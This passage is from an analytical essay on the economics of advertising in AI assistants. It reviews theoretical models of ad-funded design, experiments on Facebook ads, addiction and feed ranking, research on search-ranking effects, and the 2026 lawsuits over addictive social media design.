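A company that can set any price gains directly from improving users' benefit, because it can charge more for a better product. When the price is fixed at zero, profit becomes *D*(*u*) × *τβ*, and users' benefit affects profit only by changing how many people join or leave.

Suppose a redesign of a free service raises ad income from $10 to $12 per user but makes the service worth $4 less to each of them. If 5% of users leave, profit still rises by 14% (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14), so the company goes ahead. A company that could adjust its price would reject the redesign, because it would have to charge each user $4 less to keep them all and would gain only $2 per user from advertisers.

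Choi and Jeon argue that paying people to use a service, which amounts to a negative price, is usually impractical because people could collect the money without giving advertisers anything useful in return. The price therefore stays at zero, and a monopolist's design favours advertisers more than the design that would be best for users, advertisers and the company combined. A company that can set its price freely favours advertisers too little, unless it captures everything they gain. On this basis, Choi and Jeon predict that Google and Facebook collect too much personal data and Apple too little.

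They make one exception, for the number of ads. A company with power over advertising prices may show fewer ads to keep each one expensive, which partly protects users.

In Choi and Jeon's model, strong competition can reverse the bias when the price is zero. This differs from Ichihashi and Kim's result because people in Choi and Jeon's model of competition use only one service. A company can't take part of the time someone spends on a rival service, so it has to offer something better to get that person to switch entirely. Ichihashi and Kim note that if people in their model could join only one service, they would choose one with no addictiveness. Whether competition between assistants protects users therefore depends a good deal on whether people use one assistant or several.

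People who settle on one assistant may later find it hard to leave. Choi and Jeon expect ad-funded companies to favour users while competition is fierce and to favour advertisers once their position is secure. Their example is Facebook, which, by the legal scholar Dina Srinivasan's account, promised more privacy than MySpace and weakened that privacy after its competitors had gone. On this theory, ChatGPT's design while it competes closely with Gemini is a poor guide to its design if one of them wins.

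The model sets the cost of serving a user at zero, but a positive cost makes the bias stronger. In the example, when serving users is free, raising ad income from $10 to $12 per user is worth losing up to a sixth of them. If each user costs $8 to serve, the same change doubles the profit per user from $2 to $4, so the company could lose almost half of its users and still earn more. The model's fixed price fits free plans well but paid plans less well, because a company can charge subscribers more when it improves what they get.

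### Ads now or subscribers later

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) centres on the possibility that a free user might become a subscriber, which neither of the previous two models includes. "Generative engine" is the paper's term for a service such as ChatGPT that writes answers instead of listing links. In its model, each time a free user asks a question, the company decides whether to include an ad, and the user then either uses the answer or goes elsewhere.

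These decisions add up. Using ad-free answers builds up a person's good experience of the service, which makes them more likely to return and eventually leads them to subscribe. Seeing ads makes them more likely to give up on the service, though it can also make an ad-free subscription more appealing. The company should show an ad when

*R* × *P* ≥ *β* × *Φ*

Here *R* is the ad income if the person uses the answer, and *P* is the probability that they do. *Φ* is how much more the person will be worth in future after an ad-free answer than after one with an ad. *β* is now the weight, between 0 and 1, that the company gives to the future; earlier it stood for the value of a user to advertisers.

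With the earlier numbers, showing an ad that brings in an expected 1.8 cents loses money on average if it lowers the chance of a $188 subscription by more than about 1 in 10,000. If a person will never subscribe, the company gains from leaving the ad out only because they may stay and see more ads later. The company therefore has a financial reason to concentrate its ads on people who tolerate them, questions advertisers pay well for, and users unlikely to subscribe.

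A patient company, with a high *β*, shows fewer ads. The proof assumes that an ad-free answer always leaves the user at least as valuable to the company in future as an answer with ads would, and that this advantage does not shrink as *β* rises. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions. The finding that stronger rivals lead to fewer ads also depends on assuming that competition does not reduce the long-run advantage of ad-free answers. The assumptions behind both results are plausible for people close to subscribing and doubtful for everyone else.

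Zhang and colleagues also simulated 300 users over 20 questions under eight sets of market conditions. The best policy earned between 3.65 and 9.19 in the simulation's units, while showing ads every time earned between 0.82 and 1.83. The best policy still showed some ads but gave most of the remaining free users ad-free answers.

These results depend on users being remarkably willing to subscribe. Under the best policy, between 130 and 285 of the 300 users subscribed, or 43% to 95%. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, even after far more than 20 questions. If few people will ever subscribe, ad-free answers are worth much less in the long run, and ads become the better choice for more of the audience. Ads also did better in the simulation when advertisers paid well. Never showing ads then earned 2.34, not far above the 1.83 from always showing them.

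The model doesn't cover longer conversations, because each person asks one question per period and the company chooses only whether to add an ad. Its treatment of how much a company values future income is more relevant to OpenAI. OpenAI needs outside money to pay for its computing and has given investors ambitious targets for ad revenue. Those targets give it a reason to value this year's ad income more highly than a company with cash to spare would, even if showing fewer ads would bring in more subscribers later.

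## What users gain and lose when ads pay for access

OpenAI defends advertising mainly by arguing that most people will not or cannot pay for an assistant. After Anthropic mocked ads in assistants in its Super Bowl commercials, Sam Altman replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI also had to reach "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". He added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the whole United States used Claude. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints his full statement. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had argued that access to powerful AI would determine whether AI expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports that Sarah Friar made the same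 case at Davos, saying that the company's mission was to benefit humanity and not only the people who can pay.

OpenAI also argues that the ads are useful in themselves. People tell ChatGPT what they want and what their constraints are, so a well-chosen ad can introduce them to a product they would not have found. Small firms can reach those people too, and by August 2026 small and medium-sized businesses made up what OpenAI called a material share of its ads business. OpenAI cited an online retailer that sold three dollars of goods for every dollar it spent on ads, and a technology partner that found more than 80% of the visitors its ads brought in were new customers. But OpenAI sells the ads and picked these success stories, which don't show how many buyers would have found the product anyway or whether they were glad they bought it.

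The argument that ads pay for access is stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. Ads still cover very little of OpenAI's computing bill, and ChatGPT had a free version without ads for more than three years. But investors may not keep funding ad-free access, and a company can afford to give free users more messages or a better model if they bring in ad revenue.

It is less certain how much this helps the people Altman has in mind. Advertisers will presumably pay least to reach people who can't afford ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan at $8 a month. If the ads shown to them earn less than their answers cost, the company has to cover the difference from richer users or limit the service.

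### How much people mind ads

Two large experiments on Facebook measured what people lose by seeing ads. In the first, reported in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) treated ads as a price paid in attention. They recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension, which recorded their Facebook use for six weeks. The extension then hid most of the ads for one random group. For another, it replaced the ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group, and the researchers followed everyone for up to 19 weeks after the change.

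Hiding ads cut the ad share of what people saw on Facebook by 82%, but people spent only about 6% more time there. That increase was too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis, although it was clearer in versions of the analysis that gave less weight to a few very heavy users. Depending on the version, a 10% cut in ads would raise time spent by 0.7% to 1.6%.

Replacing the ads had no clear effect on time spent in the first six weeks, but reduced it by 13% over 19 weeks. People seemed to care more about which ads they saw than how many, which supports OpenAI's claim that relevance matters. Neither change had a detectable effect on how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, though the sample was too small to measure this precisely.

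The researchers then simulated a Facebook that charged a subscription and showed no ads. Its profits were about the same, but consumer surplus (the value people get from a service minus what they pay for it) was lower. The fee drove away far more users than ads did. When the simulated users could choose, about 17% paid to avoid ads.

To run the simulation, the researchers had to estimate what people would pay for Facebook. They took the amount people demanded to give it up and multiplied it by 0.05, a ratio from earlier research. If people would pay more than that, subscriptions would be more profitable than in the simulation. Users would probably still do better with ads, because the company would also charge more for subscriptions.

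The second experiment is larger and has run for longer. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads from the day they sign up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 53,000 people in 13 countries for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), some from that group and some who saw ads as usual. They offered each person a single amount, between $5 and $100 in the US, to stay off Facebook for a month. To give people a reason to answer honestly, they carried out a random 2% of the choices, paying 113 people a total of more than $14,400.

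The median person wanted $31.95 a month to give up ad-free Facebook and $31.04 to give up Facebook with ads. The 91-cent gap could easily be chance. The results are compatible with ads lowering Facebook's monthly value by about $3 or raising it by about $1. Either people hardly mind the ads, or useful ads make up for annoying ones.

Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. This conflict of interest worries me less because the other study reached a similar result without Facebook's cooperation.

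A bigger problem is that anyone who had left Facebook because of the ads could not answer the survey. The study also tested only the usual amount of advertising, so it doesn't show how people would react to much more.

People who tolerate ads give up little by seeing them in exchange for access, but their tolerance also gives a company less reason to limit how many it shows. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found signs that Facebook already shows fewer ads to people who are likely to mind them. Ads made up about 13% of the average feed, but the share was nearly two percentage points lower for people whose characteristics predicted that ads would put them off.

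Both experiments removed ads from Facebook and changed nothing else. People without ads still used a feed designed by an ad-funded company, and they paid the same prices in shops as everyone else. The experiments therefore measured how much ads bother people, but not how advertising affects the design of a service or the prices of advertised goods.

### When some people trust ads too much

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, modelled the effect on prices. In their model, a platform offers entertainment and a firm sells a product that suits some people and not others. An ad gives each viewer a good or bad impression of the product. People the product suits are more likely to get a good impression, but some people it doesn't suit get one too. "Sophisticated" users know how often this happens. "Naive" users underestimate it,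 perhaps because they don't realise how closely companies tailor ads to them.

Suppose the product suits half of all people, and the ad makes a good impression on 60% of that half and 40% of the rest. After a good impression, a sophisticated user puts the chance that the product suits them at 60%, or 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4). A naive user who thinks the ad misleads only 20% of the people the product doesn't suit puts the chance at 75%, or 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2). After a bad impression, the sophisticated user puts it at 40% and the naive user at 33%. Good and bad impressions are equally common, so the sophisticated user's average belief stays at 50% while the naive user's rises to about 54%.

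Now suppose someone who puts the chance at *π* buys 10*π* − *p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs $1 to make. A monopolist's best price is (10 × the average *π* + 1) / 2. If half the users are naive and only they see the ad, the results are:

| Situation (illustrative) | Price | Value of purchases minus price paid, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the ad | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Everyone sees it and interprets it correctly | $3.00 | $2.50 |
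| Naive users see it: naive users | $3.10 | $1.62 |
| Naive users see it: sophisticated users | $3.10 | $1.80 |

Ads help sophisticated users, who interpret them correctly and so buy more of what suits them and less of what doesn't. But their average purchases stay the same, so the firm gains nothing from advertising to them. It profits only from naive users, who buy too much after a good impression and also pay a higher price. Because the firm charges everyone the same price, sophisticated users lose from the increase too.

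In the full model, the platform also takes the value of the entertainment. It charges sophisticated users as much as the ad-free version is worth to them, and shows naive users so many ads that they are barely willing to stay. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. This happens only when ads mislead naive users enough. Otherwise, the platform earns more from subscriptions.

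Competition doesn't solve the problem in this model. Rival platforms cut their subscription fees to zero, but a platform can't win over naive users by removing most of its ads, because those users overrate the information in ads. Competition may reduce the number of ads, but each platform still wants them to be as persuasive as possible. Ads also weaken competition between sellers. Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until the price fell to cost. Once ads give people different impressions of the two products, each firm has customers who prefer its product and can charge them more. The price can exceed what a monopolist would charge without ads.

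Naive users can learn from disappointing purchases, which makes heavy advertising less profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a large enough tax on ad revenue would help users by pushing platforms towards subscriptions.

The model shows how such a loss could arise, but not how large it is. Nobody has measured how many people are naive in this sense, or how much they misjudge ads. Acemoglu and colleagues say the model fits pure search less well, since people there mainly want an answer and have no choice of plan. An assistant falls somewhere in between, since ChatGPT offers several plans, but someone asking which mattress to buy wants an answer. That person can also ask about the mattress in the ad, and an honest reply could correct a misleading impression, provided advertisers have no influence over the reply.

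### Ads on a menu of plans

Ji and colleagues modelled a company that offers an AI assistant through a menu of plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and price. In the model, people differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell who values it most.

If the company can't show ads, it offers nothing useful to the half of people who value quality least. Some of them would pay a little, but a decent cheap plan would tempt better-paying customers to switch to it, and the company would have to cut its premium price to keep them. With ads, improving the cheapest plans can be worthwhile even if their users pay little or nothing, because in the model a better assistant also earns more from each ad.

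In one of the paper's examples, the heaviest advertising destroys 60% of a plan's usefulness. Users then divide as follows:

| Users, from those who value quality least to most | Subscriptions only | Subscriptions and ads | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Nothing useful | Nothing useful, with ads | None |
| Next 25% | Nothing useful | Useful service with full ads | Gain |
| Next 17% | Ad-free paid plan | Cheaper plan with full ads | Gain |
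| Next 18% | Ad-free paid plan | Lower quality with some ads | Lose |
| Top 15% | Ad-free paid plan | Same plan at a higher price | Lose |

A quarter of people gain a useful assistant they would not otherwise have had. The top 15% lose even though they never see an ad, because the plans just below theirs have become worse. That makes switching down less attractive, so the company can charge them more. The person who values quality most pays about 5% more for the same service. Total consumer surplus falls by about 17%, although the company gains more than its users lose.

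In another of the paper's examples, a limit on ads can help users. Consumer surplus is 0.032 in the model's units with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, which gives premium users a better alternative and forces the company to charge them less. It still leaves enough ad revenue to make serving the lower half worthwhile.

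Setting the cap is difficult. In the same example, a much tighter cap leaves users worse off than a ban would, because most people in the lower half lose their service while others still put up with some ads. When some people get nothing useful even without a limit, as in the table, a slight limit reduces consumer surplus because it leaves a few more people with nothing useful.

The case for a moderate cap depends on ads doing a lot of damage. In the example where a moderate cap beats both alternatives, the heaviest advertising destroys 90% of an assistant's usefulness. That is far more than the Facebook experiments would suggest, but Ji and colleagues count biased recommendations, lost trust, and users withholding information the assistant needs, as well as annoyance. Evidence on those additional effects is thin. Ji and colleagues cite a survey in which 27% of 1,000 American users said ads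 would make them less willing to use personalisation, while OpenAI (2026) reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust.

The comparison also assumes that nobody would get a useful free plan without ads. ChatGPT offered one for years, and money from other sources could support one again. If OpenAI would keep a good free plan without ads, then ads bring in fewer new users than the model implies. The model is more accurate if OpenAI would otherwise cut the plan back sharply.

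Cheaper computing makes everyone in the model better off. As the cost of quality falls, each person gets service that is at least as good as before, with no more ads. The company can still earn more from advertising, because the remaining ads appear beside better answers. In one example, halving the cost raises ad revenue by about 3.6%.

### What consumer surplus leaves out

Consumer surplus measures a benefit by what someone would pay for it. If a student can afford only $1 a month for an assistant, the assistant adds at most $1 a month to the total, however much it helps with their studies. The models don't distinguish people who can't pay from people who don't much want the service, so they may understate how much free access is worth to the people at the centre of Altman's argument.

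The measure also takes people's wants as given. In the nine-year experiment, people who had been on Facebook longer, or spent more time there, wanted more money to give it up. They may have found it more useful or the habit harder to break. If an assistant made people dependent on it, they would probably demand more to give it up, and the study's method would count that as a benefit.

These calculations account for beliefs only narrowly. Acemoglu and colleagues count the harm from a mistaken belief when it leads to a bad purchase, but leave out beliefs about politics, health or other people. Ji and colleagues count biased advice as lost quality, and assume that users notice the loss and will pay less for the plan. But someone steered towards a worse mattress may never find out. That person would value the assistant as much as before, so the company would not lose the subscription income that,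 in the model, gives it a reason to limit ads.

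## What ad-funded feeds and search engines did to attention and belief

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults to find out how much phone use comes from habit and weak self-control. They tracked the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which participants found especially tempting.

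The three economists define digital addiction as habit combined with poor self-control. Using a habit-forming app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A person with poor self-control uses the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Without a habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

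To test for self-control problems, researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits that were hard to override. Although nobody paid participants to set limits, 78% set ones strict enough to stop them at times, and kept them into the final weeks. People content with their phone use would have little reason to do this. The group's phone use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

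Habit makes a self-control problem worse, because using an app more today increases the urge to use it tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would eventually spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a 31% reduction. The estimate relies on assumptions about how habits fade. The experiment also took place among volunteers early in the coronavirus pandemic. Its surveys guided people through setting their limits, so a settings menu that few people open would probably have a smaller effect.

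The 31% doesn't measure how much the companies' designs added, because people can struggle with self-control even when no company has designed a product to exploit that weakness. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), places social media and smartphones among the activities for which people most often notice self-control problems. In their earlier survey, the other leading examples were exercise, healthy eating and saving for retirement.

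### Life without Facebook or Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 1,700 users were willing to leave for $102 or less, and the researchers paid a random subset of them to do it. Leaving freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly watching television alone and partly seeing friends and family. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

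*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. The two groups were alike because everyone had agreed to leave for the full six weeks if asked. Both groups were off the platform in the first week, so the comparison covers only the last five.

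The table shows the effects of leaving, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary. A gain of 0.09 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,700 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Well-being | +0.09 | +0.060 | +0.041 |
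| Polarisation on political issues | −0.16 | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The well-being figures for 2020 come from Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025), who combined people's reports of happiness, depression and anxiety. Their exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 account for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant when adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

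On polarisation, the 2020 result deserves more weight because its Facebook sample was more than ten times as large as in any earlier experiment of this kind. The two studies also covered different elections, so both results could be right. In 2020, leaving had almost no effect on voter turnout, dislike of the other party or belief that the election was legitimate, but it did reduce political participation, mainly online.

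People who left Facebook also lost a source of news, and in 2018 their knowledge of current events fell by 0.19 standard deviations. In 2020, their overall knowledge did not change significantly, but further analysis suggested that they knew less about general news and possibly believed less online misinformation.

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to take part, and fewer than 2 in every 1,000 ended up in the main sample. People who find Facebook hardest to give up may have refused the $150, so the results may not apply to them. Meta employees helped run the experiment, but the academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

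A person who quits a social media platform alone misses what everyone else is still doing there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. If the other participants at their university left too, the average user would pay $28 for everyone to be off TikTok and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram. The researchers estimate that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would be better off if the service did not exist.

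People can demand a large sum to quit a service while others stay because they fear missing out, and consumer surplus would count that sum as a benefit. College students may feel this pressure more than other people. A popular service funded by subscriptions could create the same pressure, since it comes from other people's use.

### What engagement ranking promotes

Experiments that have people leave a service remove friends' messages, news, ads and the ranking algorithm all at once. Other experiments change only the ranking, the part a company can adjust to hold attention.

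A typical feed algorithm predicts how likely a person is to like, share or reply to each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while another has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Counting only those two actions, the first scores 0.12 and the second 0.29, so a post that starts arguments can easily outrank one that more people like.

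In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected posts from the Twitter feeds of 806 people. Each person rated some posts that the algorithm had ranked at the top and some that would have come first in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts a person follows. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the chronological ones.

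Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose, and said those posts made them feel worse about the other side. Across all topics, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Engagement therefore reflects what people want, but imperfectly. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen more posts they already agreed with.

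Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, reports an experiment on what a company would lose by removing some of the hostility. He and his co-authors recruited about 740 people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random group of them for six weeks. That group spent about 10% less time on Facebook and moved some of their browsing to other sites. They also saw fewer ads, so a service that charges for each ad shown would earn less from a less toxic feed.

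The extra use did not necessarily mean that people enjoyed the toxic posts. A separate survey experiment measured how often people clicked to see more of a post and how much they wanted to be paid to transcribe 100 posts. The results suggested that toxicity can attract clicks, perhaps out of curiosity, without improving people's experience. The evidence on well-being was mixed. An extension that hides posts leaves people with less to read, whereas a company that removed toxic posts could try to replace them with something equally engaging.

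### Feeds and political attitudes

For three months around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tested whether feed ranking affects political attitudes. Some reformers had proposed chronological feeds to reduce polarisation, and the researchers expected them to help, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a chronological feed to a random subset of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. The change reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth. Facebook users with this feed saw a little over half as much uncivil content as before, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

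In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested whether seeing too many agreeable posts polarizes people. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of their eight measures of political attitudes changed noticeably.

Critics later questioned how typical those months had been. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit untrustworthy news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated that views of such news fell by at least 24%. The ordinary feed in the chronological experiment therefore had less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the study. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the feeds people actually had,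 but the experiment can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's normal one. The emergency changes may also explain some of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds.

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on political attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension used an AI model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, it moved those posts down some people's feeds and up others'.

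People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this change to about three years of the usual trend in the United States. It is still small for any one person, and ten days is too short to tell whether it would last. The result may differ from Meta's because the extension targeted one kind of post, while a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of them for the worse.

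In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed used X more and moved to the right on several current issues. They became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and their dislike of the other side did not change significantly.

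Switching the algorithm off did not produce a comparable opposite shift. People kept following the conservative activists they had started to follow while it was on, so posts from those accounts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. The same could be true of Meta's 2020 experiments, because the participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years and three months of a different feed might not undo any earlier influence. The null results are strong evidence about the effects of switching ranking off for a few months, but weaker evidence about what ranking had done before.

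### Search rankings and undecided voters

Search engines can influence beliefs through the order of their results. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of candidates and said whom they would vote for, both before and after using a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. Everyone could reach the same pages, but some people's results listed the pages favouring one candidate first.

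The researchers measured the effect by the percentage growth in a candidate's support:

(supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

If 50 out of 100 people supported the candidate before the search and 60 did afterwards, the effect is 20%, although only 10 people changed sides. In an online experiment with 2,100 Americans, the effect was 37.1%, but most of them knew very little about the candidates, who were from an Australian election. Among 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, the effect was only about 10%. The researchers could also hide the bias, for example by placing one result for the other candidate near the top, so that few or no participants noticed it.

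In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the online experiment and tested ways to reduce the effect, using 3,600 people across three experiments. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for a candidate who began with half the vote.

| Search results | Growth in support | Support after the search |
|---|---|---|
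| Biased, no warning | 39.0% | 70% |
| Biased, with a warning | 22.1% | 61% |
| Biased, with a more detailed warning | 13.8% | 57% |
| Alternating between the candidates | None | 50% |

This is a close replication, but two of the same researchers ran it. A different team, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), found no effect of order in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed people with mild opinions a balanced set of results on a debated topic and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. People's opinions changed by similar amounts whatever the ranking. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they opened. Ranking could still matter by influencing which pages people open, especially on a subject they know little about.

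None of these experiments shows that a real search engine favours a candidate. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) recorded what people saw and clicked on Google around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. People chose more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them. Google's advertising business had therefore not made its results more partisan than what users chose for themselves, though this comparison can't rule out subtler bias.

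### The 2026 cases on addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered whether Meta and Google had harmed a young woman through the design of Instagram and YouTube. Her lawyers focused on the design rather than on what other users had posted, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jury found that the companies had deliberately built the services to be addictive, that executives knew this, and that the companies had failed to protect their youngest users. This was the first jury to find that social media apps should be treated as defective products for this reason.

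The jury awarded $6 million, half in compensatory and half in punitive damages, and found Meta about 70% responsible, according to SFist's *Meta and Google Found Liable in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as ABC News reports in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube also appealed, according to a short NewsRadio WFLA item, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

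A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) covers both verdicts. The New Mexico case relied on undercover accounts to document how adults sexually solicited children, according to CBS News. The case is evidence about safety and honesty more than addictive design.

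The largest case ended in August, a week into a federal trial in California, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. The proposed terms include a firm daily time limit for children, no notifications during school hours and limits on displaying "like" counts. The reforms depend in part on similar action by TikTok and YouTube (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, AP, 2026). That condition fits Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which a company that makes its service less addictive loses users' time to rivals that don't.

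A second Los Angeles trial was to examine features such as endless scrolling and Snapchat's streaks, which reward people for exchanging messages every day. Jury selection began on 28 October (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled two days later (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, which ended the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

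By early December, the finding on addictive design therefore rested on one jury's verdict about one person, and the companies were contesting it. The verdict matters for the third premise, that revenue incentives affect a product's design, because the jury found that the companies had made the services addictive on purpose. The jury did not estimate how many users the companies had harmed, and it did not have to decide whether they would have built something different if users had paid for it.

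### Whether advertising was the cause

Advertising is responsible for these effects only if it makes a company seek more engagement and the company then changes the design of its service to get it. Most of the experiments test neither step, because they change the ranking or remove the whole service while the company still earns its money from ads. The Facebook experiments that hid ads left the ranking unchanged.

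The best direct comparison comes from a large Chinese website that in 2007 let bloggers place ads on their blogs and keep half the revenue. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, analysed 4.4 million posts and compared bloggers who joined the programme with those who didn't. The share of posts on popular topics rose by about 13 percentage points more among those who joined. About half of that increase came from posts about the stock market, celebrities and sex.

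Advertising revenue changed what these bloggers published, but the quality of their posts also improved relative to those of bloggers who didn't join. The bloggers chose whether to join, so those who did may have been planning to seek a larger audience anyway. A blogger changing subject is also very different from a company redesigning a feed for billions of people.

Evidence from French newspapers suggests that advertising can support journalism. When French television began to carry advertising in the late 1960s, companies had less reason to advertise in newspapers. Angelucci and Cagé (2019), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, found that the newspapers most exposed to this competition cut back on journalism. Advertising had made it worth paying for reporting that attracted readers. Unlike ad-funded feeds, however, these newspapers also charged their readers, and editors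 could not adjust each copy to hold one person's attention.

Some companies pursued engagement without advertisers. Netflix began playing the next episode automatically about a decade before it sold ads, because subscribers who watch more are less likely to cancel. Overall, Twitter users slightly preferred the posts chosen by engagement ranking, so a subscription-funded feed would probably use some of the same engagement predictions.

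The experiments on X are especially weak evidence about advertising. The seven-week experiment took place in 2023, and Musk said in July of that year that the company had lost about half of its advertising revenue. The experiment can't show whether the ranking favoured conservative posts because of the owner's preferences, the behaviour of X's remaining users or a pursuit of engagement. Advertisers can also discourage divisive content, as several large companies did later in 2023 when they stopped advertising on X after their ads appeared beside antisemitic posts.

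The experiment on toxic posts gives the clearest indication of how ad funding could matter. If Facebook showed the same number of ads per hour, it could show users about 10% fewer ads when they spent 10% less time on the site. A subscription company would lose money only if those users also became more likely to cancel, and would gain if a cleaner feed made them more willing to stay. Advertising therefore makes it more expensive to remove posts that hold attention without pleasing people. This conclusion combines a measured change in use with an assumption about how each company earns money, and nobody has tested it by changing how a large feed is funded.

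Meta has come close to creating a comparison between ad-funded and ad-free feeds in Europe, where it has sold ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram since late 2023. But people who pay to avoid ads differ from people who don't, and Meta designs the service for both groups.

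## How paid promotion can enter an assistant's answers

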